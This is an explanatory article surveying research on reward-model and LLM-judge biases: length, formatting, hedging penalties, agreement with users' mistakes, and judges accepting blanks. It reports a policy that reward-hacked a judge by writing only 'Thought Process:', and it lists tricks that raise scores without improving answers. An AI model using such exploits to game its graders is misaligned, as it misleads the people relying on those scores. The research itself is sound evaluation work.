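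| Reward model (October 2024) | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 88.6% | 67.1% | 34.9% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |

Skywork's model had the best average of the nearly 40 models the researchers tested, but it did worse than chance on the hard comparisons. SOLAR, a chat model the researchers used as a scorer, was the only one of the top 20 to do better on hard comparisons than on easy ones. A bias toward plainer answers therefore already existed in 2024 but was unusual.

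The hard score reflects how reward models treat formatting as well as brevity. One of its three comparisons, detailed plain text against detailed Markdown, mostly tests formatting. Length and formatting also overlap. Removing the Markdown was supposed to leave the content unchanged, but it cut the average length of correct answers in the safety part from 385 tokens to 172.

Results also depend heavily on how obvious the error is. Skywork's model scored 28.4% on the hard comparisons in mathematics and 30.7% in code, where the concise answers are longest and the mistakes are subtle. On safety, it got 95.7% of all nine comparisons right. Even if all its errors were in the hard comparisons, it would have got about 87% of those right. The safety comparisons often pair a refusal with harmful instructions, or a useful answer with a needless refusal. When two answers differ that clearly, a reward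 model can score a 25-token answer above one with several hundred tokens. Style has more influence when the model can't identify the correct answer.

Nvidia's Nemotron scores correctness and verbosity separately, which should make the problem easier as long as the correctness score can detect errors. When Liu and colleagues plotted the two scores against each other, the correctness scores separated good answers from bad ones in the safety part but overlapped heavily in mathematics and code.

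In the more recent *BIASREDUCER* paper, Liu and colleagues, a different team from the makers of RM-Bench, tested five reward models in 2026. The models' accuracy on the hard comparisons ranged from 44.6% to 60.0%, with a mean of 52.5%. The most accurate was Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B, from the same series as three of the models in the GSM8K test.

Part of the apparent improvement since 2024 must come from how the two teams calculated their figures. RM-Mistral-7B scored 34.9% in the first paper and 44.6% in the second, while InternLM2-7B rose from 45.1% to 58.3%. If these are the same published models, they can't have improved, so the teams probably weighted the four subject areas differently or used different samples. The safer conclusion is that several capable open reward models were still not far from chance in 2026 when the correct answer had the plainer style.

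The same five models did much worse on Arena-StyleConflict, the set of 1,000 chat votes in which people had chosen the shorter response. On average, they agreed with the voter 32.8% of the time, so they scored the longer response higher in about two-thirds of the pairs. Skywork's 1.7B model agreed only 22.9% of the time, although Skywork's 0.6B and 8B models penalise padding in mathematics. InternLM2-7B was the only model to reach 50% agreement.

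Low scores on this set don't prove a length bias, because some of the votes will reflect an individual's taste or a careless click, and even a reward model that predicted the majority's opinion perfectly would disagree with those. A length bias is still the most obvious possible cause, and the contrast with GSM8K suggests that curation against verbosity works better for some kinds of question than for others. Padding doesn't change the answer to a mathematics question, but a longer response in open conversation often does contain more, and a reward model has to predict whether the user wanted it.

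### LLM judges and length-controlled AlpacaEval

Language models that compare answers and give their verdicts in words have also favoured longer answers. The best-known attempt to correct this is the length-controlled version of AlpacaEval from 2024, which adjusts the judge's verdicts for answer length.

The difference between the raw and adjusted win rates shows roughly how much the judge rewards length. In the *Bias Fitting* experiments, GPT-4 compared policies with the models they started from. When an ordinary Qwen-based reward model picked the best of eight answers, the chosen answers won 73.8% of comparisons before the adjustment and 68.3% after it. Across both base models and two ways of using the reward model, the adjustment lowered the win rate by 2.5 to 5.6 points. On this estimate, GPT-4 gave longer answers a modest advantage, much smaller than the one DeBERTa gave to padded mathematics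 answers.

The length adjustment works better for ranking whole systems than for judging single answers. Fein and colleagues point out that it learns the effect of length across all examples, but that effect can vary with the instruction.

Researchers still use length-controlled AlpacaEval, and both the *Bias Fitting* paper and Fein and colleagues reported results on it in 2026. Others now control for more than length or ask about verbosity directly. The RM-Bench paper uses Arena-Hard-Auto, an automatic benchmark that can also adjust for Markdown. It compares policies trained on four reward models. When the benchmark controlled for style, scores fell less for policies whose reward models did better on hard chat comparisons. Four is a small number, but the pattern fits the idea that a policy inherits its reward model's preference for length and formatting.

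*BIASREDUCER* instead had Claude Sonnet 5 rate quality and unnecessary verbosity separately. After training on the RM-Mistral-7B reward model, Qwen3-4B gave answers averaging 331 words, up from 274. The verbosity rating rose from 0.53 to 0.74, while quality, on a scale from 1 to 10, rose only from 4.24 to 4.29. A single win rate would have combined these two changes. The separate ratings show that, at least in another language model's judgment, most of the added words did little for the reader.

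## How do reward models score one-word replies?

Reward models give very different scores to different one-word replies, even when the question has no right answer. A few words score far above the rest, and which words these are depends partly on the language model that the developers started from. The largest study of these scores compares one-word replies only with each other, so it doesn't show whether a single word would outscore a detailed answer. In a small direct comparison on one factual question, the single word scored higher.

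### Scoring a whole vocabulary

Christian and colleagues took ten open reward models and had each one score every token in its vocabulary as a reply to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Nine of the models came from the top 20 of the RewardBench leaderboard in January 2025, and the tenth was the leaderboard's best 2-billion-parameter model. Developers had built four of the ten from Google's Gemma 2 language model and the other six from a version of Meta's Llama 3. Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens and Llama's about 128,000.

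The search covers every possible single-token reply, so it finds the true highest and lowest scores instead of estimating them from a sample. It is practical only for single-token replies, because Gemma's vocabulary allows more than 65 billion two-token replies.

Besides words, the tokens include word fragments, pieces of code, emoji, blank spaces and control tokens. Some words appear several times, because "love", "Love" and "LOVE" are separate tokens, as are versions with and without a leading space. Other words are missing because they take more than one token.

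A reward model scores each token as a complete reply, whereas a language model predicts how a reply will begin. Many lists of the tokens that Gemma language models were most likely to write next had "The" and "A" near the top, though these words are useful only for starting a reply and not as complete answers.

### The highest and lowest scores

Some form of "love" came first in eight of the ten reward models. "LIFE" came first in one and "freedom" in the other.

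Two models from the same developer can rank the rest of the replies quite differently. The one built on Gemma had "LOVE", "felicity", "wonder", "HOPE" and "bliss" among its top replies, along with "sonder", a word coined in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own. The one built on Llama put "freedom" first, closely followed by "LOVE", "LIFE", "CONNECTION" and "imagination". Grammar seemed to matter little, as the Gemma-based model scored the adjective "miraculous" slightly above "miracle".

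The scores were positively skewed in all ten models, meaning that most tokens scored fairly low and a few scored much higher than average. Skewness ranged from 0.07 to 1.76, where 0 indicates a symmetrical distribution. In the Gemma-based model just described, the average score was −5.3 across the tokens that both vocabularies share. The top reply scored about 4.6, seven standard deviations above that average, while the bottom one scored −9.6, only about three below it.

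Christian and colleagues suggest that this shape may suit reinforcement learning, which pushes a policy toward the highest-scoring replies, so small differences near the top matter more than differences near the bottom. But a reward model also has to discourage harmful replies, which requires telling bad replies apart.

The Gemma-based model gave its lowest scores to slurs, profanities, and words for violence and suffering, while the Llama-based model gave its lowest mostly to code fragments. The researchers think the first pattern comes from training for harmlessness and the second from training for helpfulness. In another Llama-based model, however, several code fragments were among the 20 highest-scoring replies, and the control token that marks the end of a text had the second-highest score. A user would normally see that reply as a blank. Some LLM judges also accept blanks or lone punctuation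 marks as correct answers.

Both models from the same developer also gave very low scores to some ordinary terms for groups of people, including words for Black people and gay people. The researchers suspect that these terms appear disproportionately in the unsafe or rejected responses in preference data, so the reward model learns to give the words themselves low scores. This is plausible, because other topics that attract hostile conversations also scored badly. One model ranked the names of the two main American political parties near the bottom, and another ranked Syria and Venezuela there. But developers document their training data poorly, and the study didn't trace any of these scores to particular examples.

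A one-word reply has no surrounding sentence to show how the speaker means the word. The reward model's learned associations with the word therefore probably affect the score more than they would in a longer reply, even if the word would be unremarkable in a paragraph about history.

### Sentiment, framing and word frequency

To find out what the high-scoring words had in common, Christian and colleagues used two published lists that rate the emotional tone of words. One labels words positive or negative, and the other rates them from −5 to 5. Positive words scored higher as answers to the "greatest thing" question, as they should.

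The scores also rose more steeply with sentiment among positive words than among negative ones.

The researchers repeated the test with "best thing ever" and "worst thing ever". For "worst", negative words scored higher, and on average the scores became more sensitive to differences among negative words. Similarly, when people are asked which of two holidays they would choose, they tend to pick the one with more attractions, and when asked which they would cancel, they tend to pick the one with more drawbacks, even if it is the same holiday. Annotators usually pick the better of two responses, not the worse. The researchers suggest that this may leave reward models less able to distinguish between bad replies.

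Common words tended to score higher too. This could be because positive words are more common in English, so the researchers reran the regression with sentiment held constant. The table lists how many of the ten models showed each effect.

| Effect | "Greatest" | "Best" | "Worst" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores are more sensitive among words that match the question's tone | 8 | 9 | 5 |
| Common words score higher | 8 | 10 | 7 |
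| Common words score higher, with sentiment held constant | 5 | 2 | 8 |

For the "best" question, the effect of frequency was statistically significant in all ten models before adjusting for sentiment and in only two afterward, so sentiment explains much of the effect. For the "worst" question, it was still significant in eight models after the adjustment. The researchers compare the frequency effect to the mere-exposure effect, people's tendency to like things they have seen often. They suggest it comes from the base model, which learned during pretraining how often each word occurs. Rare words such as "felicity" and "sonder" also scored very well, so frequency is only one influence.

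### Replies that score well for opposite questions

Reward models don't score answers to "best" and "worst" questions as exact opposites. Many words score well for one question and badly for the other, but some score badly for both, and a few, including "depends" and "impossible", score well for both.

The researchers ranked the tokens that Llama and Gemma share by the sum of their scores for the two questions. The arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores doesn't affect this ranking, because it adds the same amount to every token's sum. In nine of the ten models, the top-ranked token was a form of "subjective", "impossible", "disputed", "depends", "debated" or "opinion".

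These replies are defensible, because people disagree about the best thing ever and "subjective" points that out in one word. But the same reply would suit thousands of other questions, and it gives the user almost no information. Movva and colleagues found that, among HH-RLHF answers of equal length, those that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question were less likely to be preferred. The two results don't directly conflict, because many questions in ordinary conversations have useful answers, while "What is the worst thing ever?" has no agreed one. Christian and colleagues didn't test whether "depends" would also score well as a reply to a question of fact.

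### Comparison with human rankings

For a human benchmark, the researchers used EloEverything, a website that shows visitors a pair of things, people or concepts from Wikipedia and asks which one they rank higher. About 12,500 users had made 1.8 million comparisons among more than 7,000 items. The site uses these votes to rank the items with the Elo system from chess.

The same ten reward models scored each item as a reply to "What one single thing, person, or concept is the greatest ever?" The items averaged about two words, so some were short phrases such as "Freedom of the press".

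The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated. Agreement between the reward models and people averaged 0.29 and ranged from 0.22 to 0.39. Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.29 means the two rankings put about 65% of pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. The reward models agreed more with each other than with people, averaging 0.55, or about 78% of pairs.

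The reward models' rankings matched people's more closely on the 100 items that people ranked highest (agreement of 0.19) than on the 100 they ranked lowest (0.08). People ranked the Holocaust last, but most of the models ranked it substantially higher.

The reward models scored emotional and abstract ideas highest, and five of them ranked "Unconditional love" first. People rated nature, technology and the body higher than the models did.

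| Item | Human rank | Average rank in the reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Universe | 1 | 320 |
| Gravity | 7 | 320 |
| Technology | 47.5 | 633.5 |
| Human sexual activity | 45 | 5,913 |
| Black people | about 203 | 6,591 |

Some of the top-scoring replies are hard to explain as reflecting anyone's values. One reward model gave its highest score to "Sports bra", and another to the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*.

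EloEverything measures only roughly what people value. Its users are volunteers who may not represent the public or answer seriously, and they see pictures that the reward models aren't given. Some items had thousands of comparisons and others had six. These problems could explain part of the disagreement between the models and people, but not the disagreement among the reward models, which all scored the same items with the same prompt.

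### What reward models inherit from the base model

The contrast between "love" and "freedom" suggested that base models influence the scores, but the first study's evidence for this was inconclusive. Models with the same base ranked tokens more similarly. When the researchers accounted for each model's RewardBench rank, developer and size, though, the effect of the base model fell short of conventional statistical significance.

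A 2026 follow-up by the same group, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested the idea with the same ten reward models and 54 versions of the question. Half of the versions asked for the best thing and half for the worst, with small changes in wording. The researchers used a published dictionary that sorts words into agency (individual goals, such as "success" and "freedom") and communion (relationships, such as "love" and "friends").

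For the positive questions, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than Gemma-based models did. Both differences reversed for the negative questions. The effect was moderate, at about 0.4 standard deviations.

The difference also appeared among the highest-scoring tokens, which matter most for training a policy. On average, the top ten tokens included five communion words and no agency words in a Gemma-based model, and 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words in a Llama-based model.

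The researchers found the same contrast in the language models that the reward models were built from. To measure it, they used a result from the theory of RLHF. If training on a reward turns one language model into another, the logarithm of the ratio between a word's new and old probabilities gives the reward for that word, up to an added constant and a scale factor. Any two language models therefore define an implicit reward model, even if neither was trained from the other.

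The plain ratio can give extreme values to junk tokens that neither model would ever write. The researchers solved this by weighting it by the word's average probability:

score = ½(p + q) × (log q − log p)

Here p is the probability that Gemma assigns to the word, and q is the probability that Llama assigns to it. If Gemma gave a word a probability of 0.5 and Llama gave it 0.1, the score would be about −0.48. A junk token with probabilities of one in a trillion and one in a billion would score almost zero.

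In a comparison of the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, "Freedom" scored highest among more than 85,000 tokens. "Love" scored second lowest, just above a Markdown symbol for bold text. In further comparisons of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models of other sizes, up to 70 billion parameters, "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings.

The researchers also built their own reward models from Llama and Gemma, using identical preference data and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two models was widest at the start, narrowed over roughly the first third of training, and then stayed about constant. In runs with different amounts of data, largely removing the gap took about 100,000 pairs or more. Even that may not always be enough, since a reward model built from Alibaba's Qwen still differed from the other two after 100,000 pairs, and two published models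 with different bases differed strikingly after more than 630,000. The developers of those two published models used a method that preserves some of the base model's abilities, and it may have preserved the base model's leanings too.

These results support the idea that reward models' scores depend more on the base model when replies are unlike those in their preference data. One-word replies are probably rare in that data, but the researchers didn't count them. The gap between Llama and Gemma still shrinks with more preference data, so ordinary preference pairs must carry some information about how to score single words.

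### Adding a few tokens to a single word

Christian and colleagues also looked for high-scoring replies of several tokens. They couldn't test every combination, so they used Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an algorithm other researchers had designed to find prompts that bypass a language model's safety training. It starts from a string of placeholder tokens and repeatedly swaps individual tokens for others that should raise the score. It keeps the number of tokens fixed and may not find the highest-scoring reply.

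On the Gemma-based model with 2 billion parameters, the best single-token reply to the "greatest thing" question scored about 4.6. With three tokens, "LOVE" between two Markdown symbols for bold text scored 9.05, and "LIFE" with a bold symbol in front and a full stop after it scored 9.45. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a gain of about 4.5 points gives a predicted win rate of 99% over the bare word, although the formatting adds no information. The gap between "LOVE" and "miracle" was only about 0.7 points.

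The researchers then dropped the words "in one word" from the question and searched for longer replies. Many of the highest-scoring ones were ungrammatical, and several stressed that the question was subjective. The longer replies scored up to 9.68, but their scores can't be compared with those of the short replies because changing the prompt can raise or lower every score.

None of these tests compares a one-word reply with a normal detailed answer. The main question asks for one word, and every reply in the exhaustive search is a single token, so "LOVE" is compared with "freedom" but not with a paragraph about love. A paragraph might have scored higher for its detail or lower for ignoring the instruction. The questions also have no correct answer, so the results are little help in understanding how a reward model scores a short factual reply.

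### "Rome" against longer correct answers

*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) directly compares a one-word reply with longer ones. Nikulkov, a researcher at Meta, had one reward model score five replies to "What is the capital of Italy?" and plotted how the score changed with each token.

An ordinary reward model can't be used to score an unfinished response. It produces a number after every token, but training uses only the last one, so the earlier numbers are mostly noise. When Nikulkov tested seven ordinary reward models on pairs of responses cut off halfway, they picked the better response between 48% and 60% of the time.

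To make the earlier numbers meaningful, Nikulkov added two terms to the usual training loss for each response:

added loss = 0.1 × Σ(r_k − r_(k+1))² + 0.01 × Σ(r_k − r_final)²

Here r_k is the score after token k. The first term penalises jumps in score between neighbouring tokens, and the second penalises differences from the final score. Training adjusts the earlier score in each difference and treats the later one as fixed. The score after each token then approximates the expected final score, given the text so far.

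The version built on Qwen3-32B, which scored the replies about Italy, picked the better response 88.9% of the time when it was halfway through the responses, compared with 60.1% for an ordinary model. On complete responses, its accuracy was 93.6% and the ordinary model's was 93.5%.

| Reply | How the score moves |
|---|---|
| "Rome" | Ends highest of the five |
| "It is Rome" | Falls during "It is", then rises sharply at "Rome" |
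| "Rome, also known as The Eternal City" | Falls after "Rome", then partly recovers |
| "Rome, GA" | Falls after "Rome" |
| "Rome, also known as The City of Love" | Falls after "Rome" |

The last two replies start with the right word, but what follows makes them wrong. With "GA", the reply refers to a town in the American state of Georgia instead of the Italian capital, and the City of Love is a nickname for Paris.

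The final scores are better evidence that the reward model favours direct answers than the fall during "It is", which Nikulkov takes as a sign of this. "It is Rome" ends with a lower score than "Rome", although it contains the same information and is only two words longer. The score during "It is" is a forecast, and it could be low simply because no answer has appeared yet.

The third reply's score may fall after "Rome" for a similar reason. Once the reply continues, it could still go wrong, as the last two do, a risk it would avoid by stopping after "Rome". The score recovers only partly when the addition turns out to be true, so the correct extra fact adds nothing to the score overall.

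In another example from the paper, the prompt is a request for the first ten Fibonacci numbers, and the score falls when the response continues to an eleventh. The extra number breaks the instruction, but a nickname doesn't break any instruction in the question about Italy.

The "Rome" result comes from one question, one specially trained reward model and five replies that the author chose. It shows that a reward model can score a one-word reply above longer correct ones, but not how often this happens. The longest reply has eight words, so the example doesn't show how "Rome" would compare with a full paragraph. The question also has a complete one-word answer, unlike a question about why leaves change colour.

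## Which features of a brief reply raise or lower its score?

Starting a short answer with "I'm not entirely sure" lowers its score in most reward models, often by enough that a confident wrong answer scores higher. Bold text usually raises a score, while exclamation marks raise it with some scorers and lower it with others. Adding information also tends to raise the score, sometimes even when the information is false. The evidence on hedging comes mostly from one-sentence replies, but most of the other evidence comes from answers of ordinary length and may not apply to very short ones.

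### Desirability and information

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, separate what a response contains from how acceptable it is. They define desirability as the probability that a judge will accept the response. It depends on qualities such as correctness, consistency and the absence of toxic language, but not on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the response, and it usually grows with length. They assume that the two add up:

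quality ∝ desirability + information mass

They measure information mass as conditional entropy, which is roughly how much of the response a reader couldn't have predicted from the question.

Suppose a user asks how long to boil an egg for a firm yolk. These invented replies show how length, desirability and information can vary independently.

| Reply | Words | Desirability | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
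| "Ten minutes." | 2 | High | Low |
| "Ten minutes, then cool it in cold water, which stops the cooking." | 12 | High | Higher |
| "Three minutes, then cool it in cold water, which stops the cooking." | 12 | Low, because the yolk will be runny | Higher |
| "Ten minutes", written six times | 12 | Low, because it repeats itself | Low |

A scorer that counted only words would give all the 12-word replies the same score. By Hu and colleagues' formula, the correct 12-word reply should score higher than "Ten minutes" and the repetitive one should score lower. The formula doesn't specify how much extra information makes up for an error, so it doesn't determine whether the wrong 12-word reply should score higher than the correct two-word one.

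To test the idea, Hu and colleagues had a late-2023 version of GPT-4 compare its own ordinary answers with altered ones, so a win rate of 50% would mean the change made no difference. Pasting an answer three times tripled its length without adding information, and its win rate fell below 50%. Answers written to be biased, contradictory, illogical, toxic or full of unrelated detail did much worse than ordinary ones with similar information mass. Detailed answers beat ordinary ones, which beat concise ones.

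The copy-paste result shows that GPT-4 didn't reward length regardless of content. But an answer pasted three times looks broken, so the result is weak evidence of how GPT-4 treats subtler padding. The concise answers had both fewer words and less information, and either could explain why they lost. Entropy is also an imperfect measure of useful information, since unrelated details can be hard to predict without helping the reader.

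Comparing answers of the same length avoids some of these problems. Kim and colleagues create such pairs by removing details or substituting information while keeping the length about the same. The correct and incorrect 12-word replies about the egg are one such pair.

### When the more informative answer is wrong

Evidence from questions about images suggests that some judges would choose the wrong 12-word reply over "Ten minutes". *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) examines judges that receive an image, a question about it and two answers. In one example, the question is about the name of a park. The correct answer is that the name isn't visible, while the other answer gives an invented name, supposedly inscribed on a bench. The judge chose the invented name. When the same model was asked the question directly, it replied that the image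 didn't show the name.

The study measured this informativeness bias by having GPT-4o, without seeing the image, decide which answer in each pair was more informative. It then compared how often each judge agreed with people when people had chosen the more informative answer and when they had chosen the less informative one. GPT-4o, acting as the judge, agreed with people 85.3% of the time in the first case and 26.3% in the second, a gap of 59 percentage points. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had a gap of 40.6 points.

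Length explains only part of the gap. When Zou and colleagues kept only pairs of similar length, GPT-4o's gap shrank to 44.6 points and Gemini's to 33.7. The judges also made little use of the images. Removing them lowered GPT-4o's overall accuracy only from 66.5% to 65.5%.

The study assumes that people who chose the less informative answer did so because it was more accurate, but some may have liked it better for other reasons. Judge prompts that ask for detail may also account for part of the judges' preference for informative answers. Because the result concerns images, it doesn't show how often a text-only judge would prefer a detailed wrong answer to a brief correct one. False claims may be easier for a judge to spot when everything it needs is in the text.

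### Hedging

Fein and colleagues tested whether reward models give lower scores to replies that express doubt. They compared "The answer is X" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X", using the five reward models from their GSM8K length test. The questions came from four multiple-choice sets covering mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. Most of the replies would have been a single sentence, so this is one of the few large tests on short answers.

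They argue that a good reward model should score a direct correct answer highest, followed by a hedged correct answer, a hedged wrong answer and a direct wrong answer. Hedging makes a wrong answer less misleading, so it should raise that answer's score.

| Reward model | How often a hedged wrong answer beat the direct version, across the four sets | Fall in accuracy when the correct answer was hedged (percentage points) |
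|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 26.7–38.9% | 9.4 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 1.8–10.3% | 30.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 3.3–23.9% | 23.1 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 5.6–62.6% | 22.6 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.7–10.0% | 27.1 |

All five models generally scored the direct wrong answer higher than the hedged one. The only exception in the 20 combinations of model and question set was AllenAI's model on PlausibleQA, whose wrong options are chosen to be plausible.

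Hedging a correct answer reduced the reward models' accuracy by 22.6 percentage points on average. In 15 of the 20 combinations, the reward model scored a direct wrong answer above a hedged correct one more than half the time. On the mathematics questions, Skywork-Llama-8B picked the hedged correct answer only 26.5% of the time.

A penalty for hedging is easier to defend if it shrinks when the reward model can't identify the right answer. Skywork-Llama-8B's penalty didn't shrink on mathematics, where the model scored the direct version of the correct answer above the hedged version every time. AllenAI's model did show a difference on PlausibleQA. It scored the direct version higher 84.6% of the time when it could identify the correct answer and 23.5% of the time when it couldn't.

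The hedge adds seven words, so a preference for longer answers can't explain the lower scores. But any seven words before the answer might have lowered the score, whether or not they expressed doubt. A neutral opening of the same length would have helped test this, particularly since "It is Rome" scored below "Rome" in Nikulkov's example.

Some evidence suggests that doubt itself affects the score. When the researchers removed the direction in each model's internal state that separated hedged from direct answers, as they had done for verbosity, the penalty almost disappeared, leaving between −3.6 and 1.8 points. On a different set of responses, the corrected models favoured replies that GPT-5.1 rated as more uncertain, so the direction doesn't seem to represent just one opening phrase.

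Reward models may have learned this penalty for hedging from people, since HH-RLHF annotators showed the same tendency. "I'm not entirely sure" is useful to users before a guess but distracts them before a well-supported answer.

Agreement with the user can also raise a short answer's score. Fein and colleagues took questions on which reward models had scored the correct answer highest, then added a suggested answer to each. When the suggestion was wrong, the models favored it 24% to 63% of the time. A brief, confident answer could therefore score well partly because it repeats what the user believes.

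### Bold text, exclamation marks and paragraph breaks

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) tested formatting directly in *From Lists to Emojis*. They removed a particular feature from responses that had it, then used seven scorers to choose between the original and edited versions, with 200 pairs for each feature. A scorer that ignored the feature would choose each version about half the time.

The table shows how often five of the scorers chose the version with the feature, counting a tie as half a win.

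| Scorer | Bold | List | Exclamation marks | Affirmative tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, an LLM judge | 89.5% | 75.8% | 80.5% | 88.8% |
| Skywork-Critic, an LLM judge | 99.3% | 88.8% | 77.8% | 85.0% |
| FsfairX, a reward model | 95.5% | 68.5% | 28.5% | 59.5% |
| ArmoRM, a reward model with several sub-scores | 98.0% | 50.5% | 34.5% | 28.5% |
| OffsetBias, a reward model | 77.5% | 84.0% | 38.0% | 30.5% |

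Six of the seven scorers favoured bold text, but only four favoured exclamation marks. The three that disfavoured exclamation marks were all reward models, though they are not independent because OffsetBias is a retrained version of FsfairX. These percentages don't measure the size of the effect, because a scorer could choose bold text in 98% of pairs even if bold added only a tiny amount to almost every score.

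When two versions of a reply differed only in exclamation marks, FsfairX usually chose the one without them, though another result could look like the opposite preference. Shinoda and colleagues divided RewardBench pairs by whether the better response had more or less of a given feature. FsfairX was right 90.8% of the time when the better response had more exclamation marks and 71.1% of the time when it had fewer.

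This is probably because responses with more exclamation marks differ in other ways too, and length seems to be one of them. When Shinoda and colleagues subtracted 0.001 points per character from each score, FsfairX's gap for exclamation marks shrank from 19.7 points to 14.2. Its gap for paragraph breaks shrank much more, from 17.6 points to 5.0, so most of the apparent preference for paragraph breaks may be a preference for length. The other two reward models they tested had much smaller gaps for paragraph breaks even before this adjustment, at 2.1 and 3.8 points.

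Their comparison provides little evidence about bold text. Each of the three models scored exactly 66.67% or 100% when the better response had less bold text, which suggests that there were only a few such pairs.

A reward model can learn a preference for formatting from very little training data. Zhang and colleagues trained one on about 71,600 preference pairs, none of which contained bold text or lists. It scored the bold version of a reply higher 57.5% of the time. Adding about 500 pairs (0.7% of the data) in which the bold version always won raised this to 88%. A similarly small number of examples might affect the scores of one-word replies, but the experiment tested only formatting.

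None of these experiments was designed to test very short replies. The closest evidence is Christian and colleagues' search, in which bold symbols raised the score of "LOVE". A one-sentence reply normally has no paragraph breaks, so it may miss any credit a scorer gives for them.

### Small edits to very short answers

He, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence on short replies in *RewardExplainer*. They trained a language model to compare two responses and suggest what made one score higher, such as answering before giving context. They checked a suggestion by having another model add the feature to the lower-scoring response and remove it from the higher-scoring one. The suggestion passed if the lower score rose and the higher one fell.

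Words before the answer don't always lower a short reply's score. In one of the paper's examples, the prompt contains the statement "FM systems are used for entertainment" and asks what people use for entertainment. The reply "FM system" scored −1.82, and "According to the statement, FM systems" scored −0.62. Some of that gain may come from correcting "system" to "systems", but the opening phrase probably helped too, because removing it from a longer answer lowered that answer's score by 1.40 points.

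Visible working can raise a reply's score even when the answer is wrong. In another example, the task was to solve 2v − 24 + 26 = 0, for which the correct answer is v = −1. A short reply giving v = 4 with "Confidence: 95%" scored 2.39, while a worked solution ending in v = 24 scored 4.81. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, these scores predict that people would prefer the worked solution about 92% of the time. Adding steps to the short reply raised its score by 1.31 points, and removing them from the longer one lowered its score by 3.59.

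A clear verdict can also raise a short reply's score. In one example, a user asked why cattle can fly, and the original answer rambled and contradicted itself. Opening it with "No—cattle cannot fly" raised its score by 2.73 points. That sentence also corrected the user's false premise, so the gain may not come only from putting the answer first.

The paper also summarises suggestions from 100 response pairs into 15 general preferences of RM-Mistral-7B, a reward model from the RM-Bench tests. These include preferences for direct answers, brief justifications, visible structure, stated confidence and extra explanation that adds little information. A very short reply may therefore gain credit for being direct but lose it for giving no reason. A plain answer followed by a short explanation would satisfy both preferences.

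He and colleagues identify six tricks that may raise this model's score without improving the answer, and illustrate them by rewriting the sentence "You can expect around 70% accuracy". The rewrites include padding, more formal wording, repeating the user's details and changing "can" to "should". Another adds "80–90% confidence", which suggests that a precise statement of uncertainty may score better than a vague one. However, the paper gives no scores for these rewrites, and RM-Mistral-7B wasn't among the models in the hedging test.

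The individual examples are stronger evidence than the general list because they come with measured changes in score, but they were chosen to show the method working. For RM-Mistral-7B, between 43% and 45% of the trained models' suggestions passed in both directions. About a quarter would pass if edits moved scores up or down at random, so the suggestions are better than chance but often wrong.

### The evidence for each feature

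The last column shows whether researchers tested the feature on replies of one sentence or less.

| Feature | Effect on score | Kind of scorer | Strength of evidence | Tested on very short replies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More relevant detail | Usually raises it | LLM judge | Moderate; length also changed | **No** |
| Repeating the whole answer | Lowers it | LLM judge | Moderate; an extreme form of padding | **No** |
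| More informative but wrong | Often raises it | Vision-language judges | Good for images; untested on text alone | **No** |
| Hedging before the answer | Lowers it | Five reward models | Strong; no neutral opening for comparison | Yes |
| Agreeing with the user's mistake | Often raises it | Five reward models | Good; multiple-choice questions only | Probably |
| Bold text | Usually raises it | Reward models and LLM judges | Strong for ordinary answers | Only in searches for high-scoring replies |
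| Lists or labels | Raises it or has no effect | Reward models and LLM judges | Good for ordinary answers | One example |
| Exclamation marks | Depends on the scorer | Reward models and LLM judges | Good for ordinary answers | **No** |
| Paragraph breaks | May raise it slightly | Reward models | Weak; mixed up with length | **No** |
| Visible working | Raises it | One reward model | Weak; a single example | Yes |
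| Naming the source of the answer | Raises it | One reward model | Weak; a single example | Yes |
| Positive or common words | Usually raises it | Ten reward models | Good for questions of opinion | Yes |

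## What score does a blank or contentless response get?

Some LLM judges accept a blank as a correct answer. In tests published in 2025, Meta's LLaMA3-70B accepted a single blank space as correct on 77% to 95% of questions, depending on the benchmark, although it graded ordinary answers well. A few judges trained specifically for grading almost never made this mistake. These figures are for verifiers, and there is much less evidence on scalar reward models. The closest is from machine translation metrics, which give an empty translation a low score but not zero.

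### Ten responses without an answer

In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) report that they came across the problem while training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, with the larger Qwen2.5-72B as the judge. During training, the model's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. On 5,000 new questions, the trained model wrote only "Thought Process:" 94% of the time. Most of its other replies were similar openings, such as "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge marked about 90% of these replies as correct.

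The researchers tested ten contentless responses on a range of judges to find out how common the mistake was. Four were a blank space, a full stop, a comma and a colon. The others were "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step.", "Solution", and the words for "solution" in Chinese, Japanese and Spanish.

For each question, the judge received the question, one of these responses and the correct answer. It had to output YES if the response's final answer matched the correct one and NO otherwise. In training, the policy would get a reward of 1 for a YES and 0 for a NO. None of the ten responses contains an answer, so every YES is a mistake, and the share of YES verdicts is the false-positive rate. The instructions for the general-purpose judges also required a NO if the solution was unclear, incomplete or ambiguous, which covers these responses.

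The questions came from five benchmarks. Two are a multi-subject set of 6,000 factual and common-sense questions and NaturalReasoning, which supplied 5,000 open-ended questions. The other three are mathematics sets of increasing difficulty: GSM8K, MATH (high-school problems) and AIME (olympiad-level problems). The table shows how often eight of the judges accepted a blank space, and the last column gives the average for all ten responses.

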